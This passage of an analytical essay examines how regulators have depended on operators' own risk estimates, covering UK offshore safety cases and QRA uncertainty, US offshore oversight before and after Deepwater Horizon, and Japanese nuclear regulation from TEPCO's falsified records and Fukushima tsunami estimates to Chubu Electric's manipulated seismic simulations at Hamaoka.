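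The same assumptions determine what the company must spend on safety. According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a safety measure is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Slides from a meeting of UKOPA (2006), the association of British onshore pipeline operators, express this test as a calculation. The company divides the cost of the measure by the value of the harm it would prevent, and may decline the measure if the result exceeds a "disproportion factor", which is rarely above about 30.

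Suppose that strengthening the refuge would cost £9 million and halve its chance of failing, that the platform will run for 20 more years, and that the company values each death prevented at £2 million. The work would prevent 0.3 deaths by the first analyst's figures, worth £600,000, so it would cost 15 times its benefit. It would prevent 1.5 deaths by the second analyst's figures, worth £3 million, so it would cost three times its benefit. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to do the work under the second analyst's figures but not under the first's.

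Most workplaces do not need this arithmetic, because firms and inspectors decide what is practicable from established good practice, according to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. They add formal analysis, including cost-benefit calculations, for high-hazard, complex or novel cases, which include many offshore decisions.

Some firms have also used a QRA to argue for removing a safeguard, on the grounds that it costs a lot to maintain and is predicted to save only a fraction of a life. HSE calls this "reverse ALARP". Its laboratory listed the practice among the common abuses of risk assessment in *Good Practice and Pitfalls in Risk Assessment* (Gadd, Keeley and Balmforth, 2003), along with assessments that firms carry out to justify a decision they have already made. In its guidance for inspectors, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE expects that cases for relaxing existing controls "will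 be exceptional". The industry's manual, OGUK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), has a section on avoiding reverse ALARP. HSE is right to resist it, since an estimate that can change fivefold when two assumptions change is a poor reason to remove a working safeguard.

### How much analysts disagree

Real analysts can disagree far more than the two in the example. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports on ASSURANCE, a European project in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia store between 1998 and 2001. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and HSE's own major hazards unit. Unlike an operator's consultants, they had no client who needed a low figure. They had the same documents, visited the site and could question its staff.

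Six of the teams calculated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. The largest differences between their estimates were by a factor of 10,000 or more. For the rupture of one 10-inch pipe, the estimates ran from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years. One trivial reason was that the teams had assumed different lengths of pipe, from 10 to 900 metres, and different hours of use. When the organisers fixed the lengths, hours and numbers of deliveries and had the teams recalculate, the highest estimate for that pipe was only six times the lowest.

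For four of the eleven accidents, however, the highest estimate was still more than 200 times the lowest. The largest ratio, 14,000, was for a break in the connection between a road tanker and its unloading arm. One team had split this accident into four causes, found published data for only one and guessed the rest, and the guesses made up most of its total. For the rupture of a road tanker's own tank, the recalculation increased the ratio from about 150 to about 3,000.

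The teams also disagreed about consequences. If a ship's tank split and spilled refrigerated ammonia on the water, the teams' estimates of how much would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" of the main storage tank to mean that the entire contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner tank failed but the concrete outer wall held the contents, and one assumed that part of the roof collapsed. When the teams combined frequencies and consequences, the zone in which a resident's risk of death exceeded 1 in 100,000 a year had an average radius of 125 metres in one analysis and 1,310 metres in another. A planning authority using the first figure might permit houses that it would forbid if it used the second.

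Some of this spread arose because the teams had less contact with plant staff than a real analyst would, and better failure data have become available since. But Lauridsen and colleagues traced most of the causes to analysts' judgement, such as which database to use and even which number to take from it. They also cite an earlier exercise in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the differences between teams. A regulator therefore can't learn the real uncertainty by asking an operator to state a margin of error.

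The teams largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely. So a QRA seems fairly reliable for ranking the hazards of one plant and deciding what to fix first. It is much less reliable for showing that a plant's risk is below a fixed limit, which is what an operator needs to show. A company that can choose its consultant, or the database its consultant uses, can pick from a wide range of results without anyone lying.

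Regulators had little to check these choices against when the regime began. No standard reference works existed, and individual operators and consultants held most of the expertise, according to Spouge (1999), who wrote a guide to offshore QRA partly for this reason. HSE found that QRA was often the only part of the safety case that operators gave to contractors, and some of the operators' managers doubted how far they could rely on the resulting figures for loss of life.

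### Arguing that a system is safe

Safety cases have spread to railways, military equipment and, recently, AI. In the best-known failure, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely touched a very hot air duct, a danger that had been present in the design for decades.

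BAE Systems completed a safety case for the Nimrod about two years before the fire. Staff at the Ministry of Defence managed the work, and another company, QinetiQ, gave independent advice. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer. A careful reader could have found those gaps without any knowledge of aircraft, but each of the three organisations seems to have relied on the others.

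In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the task of showing that a system is safe leads people to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Her criticism applies even to an honest firm, and it fits Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX, which left out the warnings most likely to confuse a pilot.

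Defenders of safety cases mostly accept these faults and call them misuse. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who developed a widely used notation for safety arguments, had himself described several of them in *Are 'Safety Cases' Working?* (2008), including safety cases written to justify a design that is already finished. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and the work of the organisation's own people. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose that authors record and address each reason their argument might fail.

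Safety cases could also be defended on the grounds that detailed rules don't remove the bias, since Boeing's engineers worked under plenty of them, and that a safety case at least sets out its reasoning for critics to attack. That is an advantage if there is a critic. Bloomfield and Rushby's list of objections would help an author look for mistakes, but one who mainly wants the case accepted is likely to leave out the objection that would shut the platform down. Leveson's proposal therefore needs somebody other than the operator to challenge the case, with enough time and access to build a rival calculation, whereas HSE's assessors mainly read the operator's.

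### Did platforms become safer?

The government's economists had predicted that better hardware would cut the risk of a major disaster by 90% within three years. To see whether the regime was working, HSE examined 13 safety cases that gave individual risk before and after the planned improvements. Seven of the installations started above the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, and only one would still exceed it after the improvements. HSE calculated that expected deaths on all 13 would fall from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

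All these figures came from the operators and their contractors, so HSE was judging the regime by the estimates the regime was meant to control. HSE acknowledged the uncertainty but suggested that many of the errors would cancel out when comparing risk before and after. Errors do cancel out if an analyst makes the same mistake both times, but not if an operator overstates only the initial risk, which would make its improvement plan look more impressive.

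The starting figures look high. HSE reached four deaths a year by multiplying each individual risk by twice the number of people on board, to include the crew ashore. But it also defined individual risk as the risk to someone continuously exposed, in which case the doubling is a mistake and the total is about two. The 13 installations had only about 8% of the offshore workforce, so even two deaths a year among them would correspond to 25 a year across the industry, or the death toll of a Piper Alpha about every seven years. There had been one such disaster in British waters in more than 20 years of production. HSE had not tested whether the sample was representative, so it may have contained unusually dangerous platforms, but the operators may also have overstated the original risk.

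The later accident record is better evidence because it does not depend on anyone's model. No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since 1988. That is encouraging, but if such disasters had continued at an average of one every 20 years, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing none in the 38 years since.

Leaks ought to be more informative because they are common enough to count, but nobody can compare the leak rate under safety cases with the rate before them. Systematic records only began in 1992, on Cullen's recommendation. Reported releases of oil and gas fell a long way between the 1990s and the mid-2010s, though not smoothly. HSE counted 61 major or significant releases in the year to March 2009 and 85 the following year. Production also fell by more than half after 1999, which could explain part of the decline, and the operators themselves report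 the leaks.

Even complete records of leaks and deaths would not show how much the safety cases contributed. The regulations covered every installation at once, which left no comparison group. Companies had started fitting emergency shutdown valves to pipelines before the regulations existed, partly because a separate 1989 law required them. HSE estimated that the industry spent £2.3–2.6 billion on safety measures after Piper Alpha up to the end of 1995, and attributed only about half of it to the safety case rules, though companies may have spent some of the rest in anticipation of them. Companies were also automating platforms and reducing crews for commercial reasons, which reduces deaths even if the equipment is no safer. Of the 21 companies that HSE's researchers surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited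 Cullen's report.

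## Estimates the regulator could not check: US offshore drilling before 2010

American offshore operators, unlike British ones, did not have to argue in a safety case that their installations were safe. Their regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), worked from plans and permit applications and rarely checked the most important numbers in them. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and later sank. Eleven crew members died. The Outer Continental Shelf (OCS) Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010) puts the spill at about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The board consisted of three senior officials of the Interior Department, to which MMS belonged. The Outer Continental Shelf is the seabed under federal waters.

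### One agency for leases, revenue and safety

The Interior Department created MMS in 1982. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from the leases and enforced the safety rules. The presidential commission on the spill concluded that "from birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling," as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The department's inspector general reported in 2008 that some MMS employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and taken drugs and had sex with employees of the firms they regulated, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026).

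MMS would have struggled even if none of its staff had behaved improperly, because it had too few people. In the Gulf, 55 inspectors covered about 3,000 facilities, while five covered 23 in the Pacific. Oil production from federal waters had grown by 185% since 1982, but the agency's staff had shrunk by 36% since 1983. In the New Orleans district, applications to modify drilling permits rose by 71% between 2005 and 2009. Engineers told the OCS Safety Oversight Board that some operators called one district office after another until someone approved their request.

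The inspectors had no formal training programme, and some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting. They worked alone on 41% of inspections in 2009 and rarely arrived unannounced. Several said operators stopped work in certain areas while an inspector was on board. One new inspector cited several violations on his first day on a platform, and the company complained about his "rude and unprofessional behavior" before he got back to the office. The maximum fine was $35,000 per violation per day, while many operators spent $500,000 to $1 million a day running a facility.

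MMS took some of its technical rules from the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association that also writes engineering standards. MMS regulations referred to fewer than 80 of API's roughly 240 standards on exploration and development. That fraction doesn't show whether MMS relied on the industry too much or too little, because adopting few standards leaves gaps in an agency's rules, while adopting all of them lets the industry write the rules. The board was more worried that MMS might not have enough experts to judge which standards to adopt. The presidential commission doubted that API could set standards reliably while also being the industry's main lobbyist, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*.

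### The Macondo paperwork

The Minerals Management Service studied the effects of oil spills before it sold BP the lease, but did not study them again for the well. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that guides federal agencies on environmental reviews, reconstructed the sequence in its *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010). The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to consider environmental effects before they make a decision. The most thorough review is an environmental impact statement. An agency can skip both that and a shorter assessment by applying a categorical exclusion, which covers types of activity that normally have no significant effect.

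MMS finished two impact statements in April 2007, one for its national leasing programme and one for 11 lease sales in the western and central Gulf. In both, MMS concluded that oil from a deepwater spill would break down before it reached the shore and have a "minimal" effect. It based this on spills in US waters since 1964, the wells' distance from shore, the warm water and the clean-up it expected. The largest spill category in the second statement was over 10,000 barrels, and Macondo released nearly 500 times that amount. In both statements, MMS also expected ordinary clean-up methods to work because the oil would rise to the surface. It cited an experiment off Norway in 844 metres of water, but the water at Macondo was about 1,520 metres deep.

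In October 2007 a shorter assessment of the sale that included BP's block found no new significant effects. BP obtained the lease and submitted an exploration plan, which MMS approved under a categorical exclusion. The reviewers considered fixed features such as shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries. They did not analyse spills or blowouts, in which a well goes out of control, because the lease-sale documents had already covered them. MMS also applied an exclusion to each drilling permit. It approved the first in nine days and two later ones on the day BP applied. The second of those same-day approvals came on 15 April 2010, five days before the explosion.

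The law gave MMS at most 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, which left little time for a real study. The Gulf exemption dated from 1986, when companies had drilled at least 330 deepwater wells there. By 2010 the total was 3,754. Exploration plans elsewhere in the country were not exempt, according to Lopez in *Ecology Law Quarterly*. ProPublica could not establish how MMS had justified exempting the Gulf, where most American offshore drilling takes place.

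BP's exploration plan for its well gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day and cited a separate response plan to show that the company could handle 300,000. An MMS office compared the two figures, both of which came from BP. Gulf staff reviewed about 170 such response plans, many more than 500 pages long. Some told the OCS Safety Oversight Board that the review was designed to confirm that the required sections were present. They did not verify the worst-case calculations. Inspectors did not confirm in advance that the contractors' equipment listed in the plans was available, and the Coast Guard, which was responsible for carrying out the plans, often did not review them.

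BP's well took 87 days to cap, according to *Dirty Drilling* (Voitier and Hoskins, 2019), a report for the campaign group Oceana.

| Quantity | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case flow | BP's exploration plan | 162,000 barrels a day |
| Spill that BP could handle | BP's response plan | 300,000 barrels a day |
| Longest flow in a worst-case calculation | MMS regulation | 30 days |
| Time needed to control a deepwater blowout | MMS assessment, 2000 | 60 to 120 days |
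| Time taken to cap Macondo | Outcome | 87 days |
| Oil released | Official estimate | About 4.9 million barrels, or 56,000 a day on average |

BP's worst-case estimate was nearly three times the average flow from the well, but its estimate of its response capacity was too high. If BP could have handled 300,000 barrels a day, as it claimed, it should have coped easily with the actual flow, which was less than a fifth of that. BP could report a high worst case with little consequence as long as it could claim an even higher capacity and nobody tested the claim. The response plans also covered collecting oil from the surface but not stopping it at the well.

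MMS set the other weak number, the 30-day limit. Its staff had estimated in 2000 that controlling a deepwater blowout could take up to 120 days, so the regulation counted only a quarter of the oil that such a blowout might release. At BP's worst-case rate, about 4.9 million barrels would flow in 30 days and about 19 million in 120 days. The 30-day total happens to match what Macondo released at a lower rate over a longer time, but the lease-sale analysis had not prepared the agency for a spill of that size.

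The same staff assessment put the frequency of blowouts at about seven per 1,000 wells, and the 2007 statement for the lease sales reported that 21% of blowouts spilled oil or drilling fluid. Together, these figures imply a spill from about one well in 700. In 2000, MMS called an underwater release of oil "a very low-probability event". That is reasonable for a single well, but companies drilled thousands, so some releases were almost certain, even if most would be small.

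MMS had only a short record on major blowouts in deep water. By 1995, companies had drilled 901 deepwater wells in the Gulf without one. If the true rate had been one in 300 wells, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. The staff recommended more research on deepwater blowouts, but MMS decided that none of it was important enough to delay drilling decisions.

### Did one company fail, or the regime?

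The presidential commission reported in January 2011 that the spill was foreseeable and preventable, and that neither industry nor government had been ready to contain a deepwater blowout. It concluded that the errors were not those of a single company, according to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research organisation. API objected to casting doubt on the entire industry because of a "single incident". The Interior Department now holds a similar view. Its July 2026 order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, attributes the disaster primarily to operational failures by companies and operators, not to MMS's organisation. The order cites "reviews" without naming any.

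This may well explain the blowout. Companies drilled the well, and they had drilled thousands of others in deep water under the same regulator without a comparable spill. More inspectors might not have prevented the blowout. MMS's informal policy was to inspect each Gulf drilling rig once a month, and a crew can make a fatal mistake within hours.

But the companies' mistakes on the rig don't explain why MMS had accepted BP's claim to a response capacity it did not have. MMS reviewed other operators' plans in the same way, so it would probably have accepted a similar claim from any of them. Because these reviews were the agency's routine work, they are better evidence of how the regime worked than a single blowout is. Part of a regulator's job is also to catch companies that operate badly, so BP's failures don't excuse the agency's.

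### The break-up and the merger of 2026

A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered MMS to be split up. From 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement enforced safety rules, and a third office collected the revenue. Both bureaus still answered to the same assistant secretary. Britain had gone further after Piper Alpha by moving offshore safety out of its energy department. But Japan's nuclear safety regulator was still inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

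The department also required operators to have a safety and environmental management system, meaning documented procedures for finding and controlling their own hazards. Officials had been considering such a rule for many years before the spill, and API had opposed it. The department tightened its requirements for well control and for blowout preventers, the valve assemblies meant to seal a well that is going out of control. It also introduced independent third-party verification. These changes address the weakness at Macondo only if somebody outside the company tests its claims, which documented procedures do not guarantee.

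On 10 July 2026 the Department of the Interior merged its offshore leasing and safety bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration, whose director is responsible for both functions. Revenue collection remains independent. The department argues that the two bureaus duplicated management and computer systems, and that one agency can follow a project from lease to removal. An association of offshore developers told the Associated Press that overlapping agencies could cause inconsistencies and delays.

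People who had investigated the old regime warned that the merger could harm safety oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Democratic lawmakers asked for an inquiry (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). In late August the acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton, an oilfield services company (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*).

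Under the order creating the agency, the safety reforms made since 2010 remain in full force. Less than four weeks after the order, the department proposed easing the Obama-era safety requirements for Arctic drilling. It was the Trump administration's second attempt to do so, according to *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026).

The merger restores a conflict of interest that the 2011 division was meant to reduce. Staffing may matter more to whether the agency can check an operator's numbers, since even a separate safety bureau would have to accept them if it lacked the right engineers. The Department of the Interior's *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the two bureaus' combined staff at the equivalent of 1,304 full-time employees in 2025 and 1,096 in 2026, and requests 874 for 2027, which would be a cut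 of a third in two years. Some of the cut reflects the end of the budget for offshore renewable energy, so it is unclear how much safety work would lose. But the request would also cut spending on environmental programmes and enforcement by a third in one year, and spending on the activity that includes both leasing and inspections by about a fifth.

The agency oversees nearly 1,300 structures, fewer than MMS did, and carries out about 12,000 inspections a year, or roughly nine per structure. Its inspectors may therefore be less stretched than those of 2010. But frequent visits to platforms would not have exposed BP's claim about its response capacity. That would have taken engineers who could recalculate the flow from a well, and response exercises to test how much oil the listed equipment could recover. The July order requires the director to expand the safety and inspection programme and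 report on it within a year, which will be difficult if Congress approves the staff cuts.

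## A regulator inside the ministry that promotes the industry: Japanese nuclear power

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's nuclear plants from January 2001 to September 2012. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power, a conflict much like the one inside the US offshore agency. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed NISA's licensing decisions, but it was small and could only advise.

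METI moved its career officials to new posts every two or three years. An official who had just learned to read a seismic calculation at NISA might go next to trade policy, or to the office that promoted reactors. NISA therefore got much of its technical knowledge from the utilities and the companies that built their plants. In 2003 the government created the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) to carry out inspections and analysis for NISA, but JNES recruited many of its specialists from the same companies. In 2011 it came out that JNES inspectors had been copying inspection documents from drafts written by the companies they inspected.

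### The records that operators falsified

In July 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected Japanese reactors for General Electric, wrote to the Japanese government about the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant. He reported that records of a 1989 inspection hid cracks in a steam dryer, which removes moisture from steam before it reaches the turbine, and that someone had cut footage of the damage from a video. Officials asked TEPCO about the allegations and gave the company papers that identified Sugaoka. The inquiry made little progress until General Electric began to cooperate.

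On 29 August 2002, two years after the letter, NISA announced 29 suspected cases from the late 1980s and the 1990s, at 13 reactors in three TEPCO plants. It later judged 16 of them to be real problems. In most cases, staff had found cracks in parts inside the reactor and had left them out of reports or repaired them without telling the government. A worse case emerged that autumn. TEPCO staff had pumped air into a containment vessel during leak tests in 1991 and 1992 so that it would seem to leak less. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

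The rules had given engineers a motive to hide cracks. They required operating reactors to meet the standard for new ones and included no agreed method for deciding whether a crack was small enough to leave alone. An engineer who thought a crack was harmless could report it and risk a long shutdown, or say nothing. From October 2003, the law allowed operators to assess cracks by a defined method. It also required them to carry out and record inspections they had done voluntarily before, and it raised the penalties for false reports.

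In late 2006, after power companies admitted falsifying data about dams, the government ordered them to search their records for other misconduct. In March 2007 the companies reported more than 10,000 irregularities at hydroelectric, thermal and nuclear plants, most of them minor. One was a criticality, an unplanned nuclear chain reaction, at Hokuriku Electric's Shika plant in June 1999. Three control rods had slipped out of a reactor while it was shut down for maintenance with its lid open. The chain reaction lasted about 15 minutes, and the plant's managers agreed not to report it. TEPCO then found signs of a similar event at Fukushima Daiichi in 1978 that had lasted more than seven hours. Rods had also slipped at several other plants between 1978 and 1999, and an honest report in 1978 could have warned all of these plants.

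After 2007, operators had to report any unplanned movement of control rods during a shutdown, and NISA made them revise their safety rules. These reforms improved the records of past events but did little about estimates of events that had not yet happened, for which there was no record to falsify.

### The tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi

The government licensed Fukushima Daiichi in 1966 for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the highest wave recorded at a nearby port. TEPCO built the main buildings of the first four reactors 10 metres above the reference sea level and the seawater cooling pumps 4 metres above it.

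In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. An analyst models the fault behind each large historical earthquake, varies its position and angle within plausible limits, and keeps the highest wave that results at the site. The estimates averaged about twice the heights in the historical record, so the method was cautious in that respect. But it could not predict a large wave from a stretch of seabed where nobody had recorded a large earthquake. More than half the members of the committee that developed the method worked for utilities or their affiliates, and the utilities paid for the research.

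TEPCO applied the method and reported 5.7 metres to NISA, which asked for nothing more. But that July the government's own earthquake research headquarters published its view that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan, including off Fukushima. It put the chance of one somewhere along the trench at about 20% in 30 years. In August a NISA official asked TEPCO to calculate what such an earthquake would do at its plant. The company's staff resisted for about 40 minutes, according to an internal email that later surfaced in court, and NISA dropped the request.

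TEPCO finally ran the calculation in 2008, while it was reviewing its plants under new seismic guidelines. The result was up to 15.7 metres.

| Year | Basis of the figure | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest wave recorded at a nearby port | 3.1 metres |
| 2002 | The engineering society's method | 5.7 metres |
| 2008 | The research headquarters' earthquake, placed off Fukushima | Up to 15.7 metres |
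| 2008 | A model of a tsunami in the year 869, based on sand deposits | About 9 metres |
| 2009 | The engineering society's method with newer seabed data | 6.1 metres |
| 2011 | Flood level measured around the first four reactors | About 11.5 to 15.5 metres |

Sakae Muto, a senior executive in TEPCO's nuclear division, learned of the 15.7-metre estimate in June 2008. In July he decided to have the engineering society study the question before the company built anything, and TEPCO added no temporary protection in the meantime. TEPCO told NISA about the 9-metre estimate in 2009 but did not report the 15.7-metre estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The tsunami flooded most of the plant's emergency generators and switchboards, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

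The 2008 estimate was very close to the actual flood height, partly by luck. TEPCO had modelled an earthquake of about magnitude 8.3, while the real one was magnitude 9.0 and released more than ten times the energy. But the estimate did not need to be accurate, because any figure well above 10 metres meant that the sea could reach the generators. NISA had asked the right question in 2002, and from 2003 it could have had JNES run the calculation.

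### Core-damage frequencies that left out the sea

Japanese operators also published core-damage frequencies, which are estimates of how often a reactor's fuel would be seriously damaged. Their figures were generally below once in a million reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and some were below once in ten million.

Japan's commercial reactors had accumulated about 1,500 reactor-years of operation by March 2011, when three of them melted down. The country's Atomic Energy Commission calculated this as one accident per 500 reactor-years. It seems fairer to count one accident in 1,500, since a single wave caused all three meltdowns, and nobody can measure a rate from one event. Still, if the true frequency had been one in a million per reactor-year, the chance of any such accident by then would have been about 0.15%.

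The published figures left out earthquakes and tsunamis. They covered equipment failure and human error inside the plant, and could have been accurate for those. Multiplying small probabilities together is reasonable for such failures, because one generator rarely fails and a second rarely fails at the same time for an unrelated reason. But a flood disables both at once, along with the switchboards needed to distribute power from any other source. Suppose that a wave above 10 metres had been expected only once in 10,000 years, with an even chance of destroying the cooling. Tsunamis alone would then have contributed one core melt per 20,000 years, 50 times the total for a plant whose published figure was one in a million a year.

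The regulators had endorsed a similar gap in planning. In its 1990 design guide, the Nuclear Safety Commission told operators that they need not plan for a long loss of power, because it expected crews to repair the power lines or the generators. The loss of power at Fukushima Daiichi lasted more than a week.

### Capture or hindsight?

Parliament's own commission on the accident, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, reported in July 2012 that the disaster was "manmade" and that the industry had captured its regulators. The utilities knew more than NISA did and lobbied hard against any rule that might shut existing reactors or weaken their position in lawsuits. The commission also found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a wave above the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. NISA issued no order and left TEPCO to decide what to do.

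Some of this was dependence rather than capture, because an agency whose staff change jobs every two years will struggle to win an argument about earthquake faults. NISA's inaction on flooding is better evidence of capture, because it took no expertise in earthquakes to see that water would ruin the switchboards or to set a deadline for waterproofing them.

TEPCO's defenders reply that the danger looks obvious only in hindsight. Scientists did disagree about the source of the tsunami. The research headquarters graded its confidence in parts of its forecast as low, the government's disaster council did not use the forecast in its own planning, and almost no seismologist had expected a magnitude 9 earthquake there. This makes TEPCO's doubts about the 15.7-metre estimate understandable, but it is a weaker excuse for doing nothing while the experts deliberated. Japan Atomic Power, which runs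 the Tokai 2 plant farther down the coast, had begun building a higher wall around its seawater pumps in response to a new estimate. The wall was unfinished in March 2011, but it saved enough of the pumps to keep two of the three emergency generators running.

The courts were also divided. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court ended the case in their favour in March 2025. In a shareholders' suit in 2022, other judges on the same district court found the government's forecast reliable enough to require action and ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment in June 2025. Residents who sued the state had won three of four appeals when the Supreme Court ruled against them in June 2022. The majority held that a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate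 would probably not have stopped the larger wave that came, and did not settle whether the tsunami was foreseeable. One justice dissented, partly because watertight doors might have worked even if a sea wall had not.

These judges were deciding whether to convict or bankrupt individuals, or to make the state pay, and that takes stronger evidence than a regulator needs. A regulator can order watertight doors against a hazard that is merely plausible.

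### The regulator created in 2012

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. It is attached to the environment ministry, but ministers cannot direct its decisions. The law forbids its staff to transfer back to ministries that promote nuclear power, although it allowed exceptions for the first five years. In 2014 the NRA absorbed JNES and several hundred technical specialists.

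The ties to METI remained. By 2022, former METI officials held the top posts in the NRA's secretariat. That year, secretariat staff met privately with METI officials to discuss extending the lives of reactors, before the commissioners had taken up the subject.

The greatest change was that new standards, in force from July 2013, applied to existing reactors. NISA had no clear legal power to impose new requirements on plants that were already licensed. The NRA made every operator re-estimate the earthquakes and tsunamis its plant could face and pass a review before restarting. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident have resumed operation. The NRA has also enforced deadlines, and in 2020 Kyushu Electric had to stop a reactor at its Sendai plant because it had not finished its anti-terrorism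 facilities in time. Since April 2020 inspectors have been able to enter any part of a plant and examine its records at any time.

Expertise remains a concern. In early 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency sent 23 reviewers to examine the NRA. According to the NRA's annual account, *Activities of the Nuclear Regulation Authority* (2026), their preliminary advice praised its leadership and transparency. They also urged it to plan several years ahead to keep the specialists it needs for independent decisions, and the government to let it hire more flexibly.

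### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquakes

The NRA still relies on the operator's own calculation of the hazard, and Chubu Electric exploited this at its Hamaoka plant, which stands on the Pacific coast above the expected source of a great earthquake. In 2014 and 2015 Chubu applied to restart two of the plant's reactors, which required it to estimate the strongest shaking that might hit the site. A lower estimate would mean less reinforcement and a shorter construction period. In September 2023, according to AFP, the NRA accepted an estimate of 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity.

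For part of the estimate, Chubu's engineers simulated a fault breaking and calculated the waves that would reach the plant. The simulation includes random elements, so each run gives a different wave. Chubu told the NRA that it generated 20 waves for each set of conditions and used the one closest to their average as the "representative" wave. But its staff picked the representative wave first and then chose 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The outside lawyers who investigated for Chubu examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices in at least 208.

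The trick is easy with enough runs to choose from. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) reported that Chubu's selection involved nearly 30,000 data points in some cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the peak shaking averages 1,000 gal across all runs, with a standard deviation of 150. About one run in eleven will then fall below 800. An engineer with 1,000 runs has around 90 such waves, more than enough to assemble a set of 20 that averages 800. A reviewer who checks only that set will find that the representative wave is the one closest to the set's average.

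A regulator could catch this with the same arithmetic. The average of 20 honest runs would vary by only about 34 gal (150 divided by the square root of 20), so it would nearly always land between 930 and 1,070. If the NRA had run the simulation 20 times with its own random numbers, an average of 800 would have looked impossible. Real waves contain many frequencies, which would make the comparison messier, but the same check would work.

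The NRA learned of Chubu's misconduct from a whistleblower, who contacted it in February 2025. Chubu's managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. The NRA began questioning the company in May, and Chubu admitted the misconduct on 18 December and announced it on 5 January 2026. The NRA treated this informant much better than its predecessors had treated Sugaoka. It normally publishes its dealings with power companies but kept these secret, partly to protect the source, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. In July the authority's staff reported that Chubu had gone on tampering during the inquiry by overwriting data, and the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said he suspected a cover-up.

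Chubu first dated the misconduct to around 2018, but the lawyers found that it had begun by 2012 and blamed pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. An unnamed source told Kyodo News, in *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026), that it may have begun after an earthquake in 2009 shook one Hamaoka reactor beyond its design limits. If so, it began before the NRA and the stricter standards existed, and the standards could only have given the company a reason to continue.

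### What the NRA has done since

The NRA stopped the review in January, ordered Chubu to report the facts, and sent inspectors to its headquarters on 26 January. The commissioners discussed rejecting the application and revoking the plant's permit, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator's HQ over data fraud*. Chubu withdrew the application on 25 September, the first time an operator had done so because of misconduct. Its chairman and president resigned. The new president, Minoru Yasui, has said the company may recalculate its earthquake estimates and apply again, which would restart the review from the beginning.

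In October, a court in Shizuoka dismissed a suit by residents who wanted to keep the reactors shut. The judge said that Chubu had in effect obtained the NRA's assessment by deceit, and that a restart was now too unlikely for the residents to need an injunction. In November, METI ordered the company to reform. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) describes the company's response, which included penalties for seven former executives. Chubu asked the president at the time of the misconduct to return half of his pay for six months.

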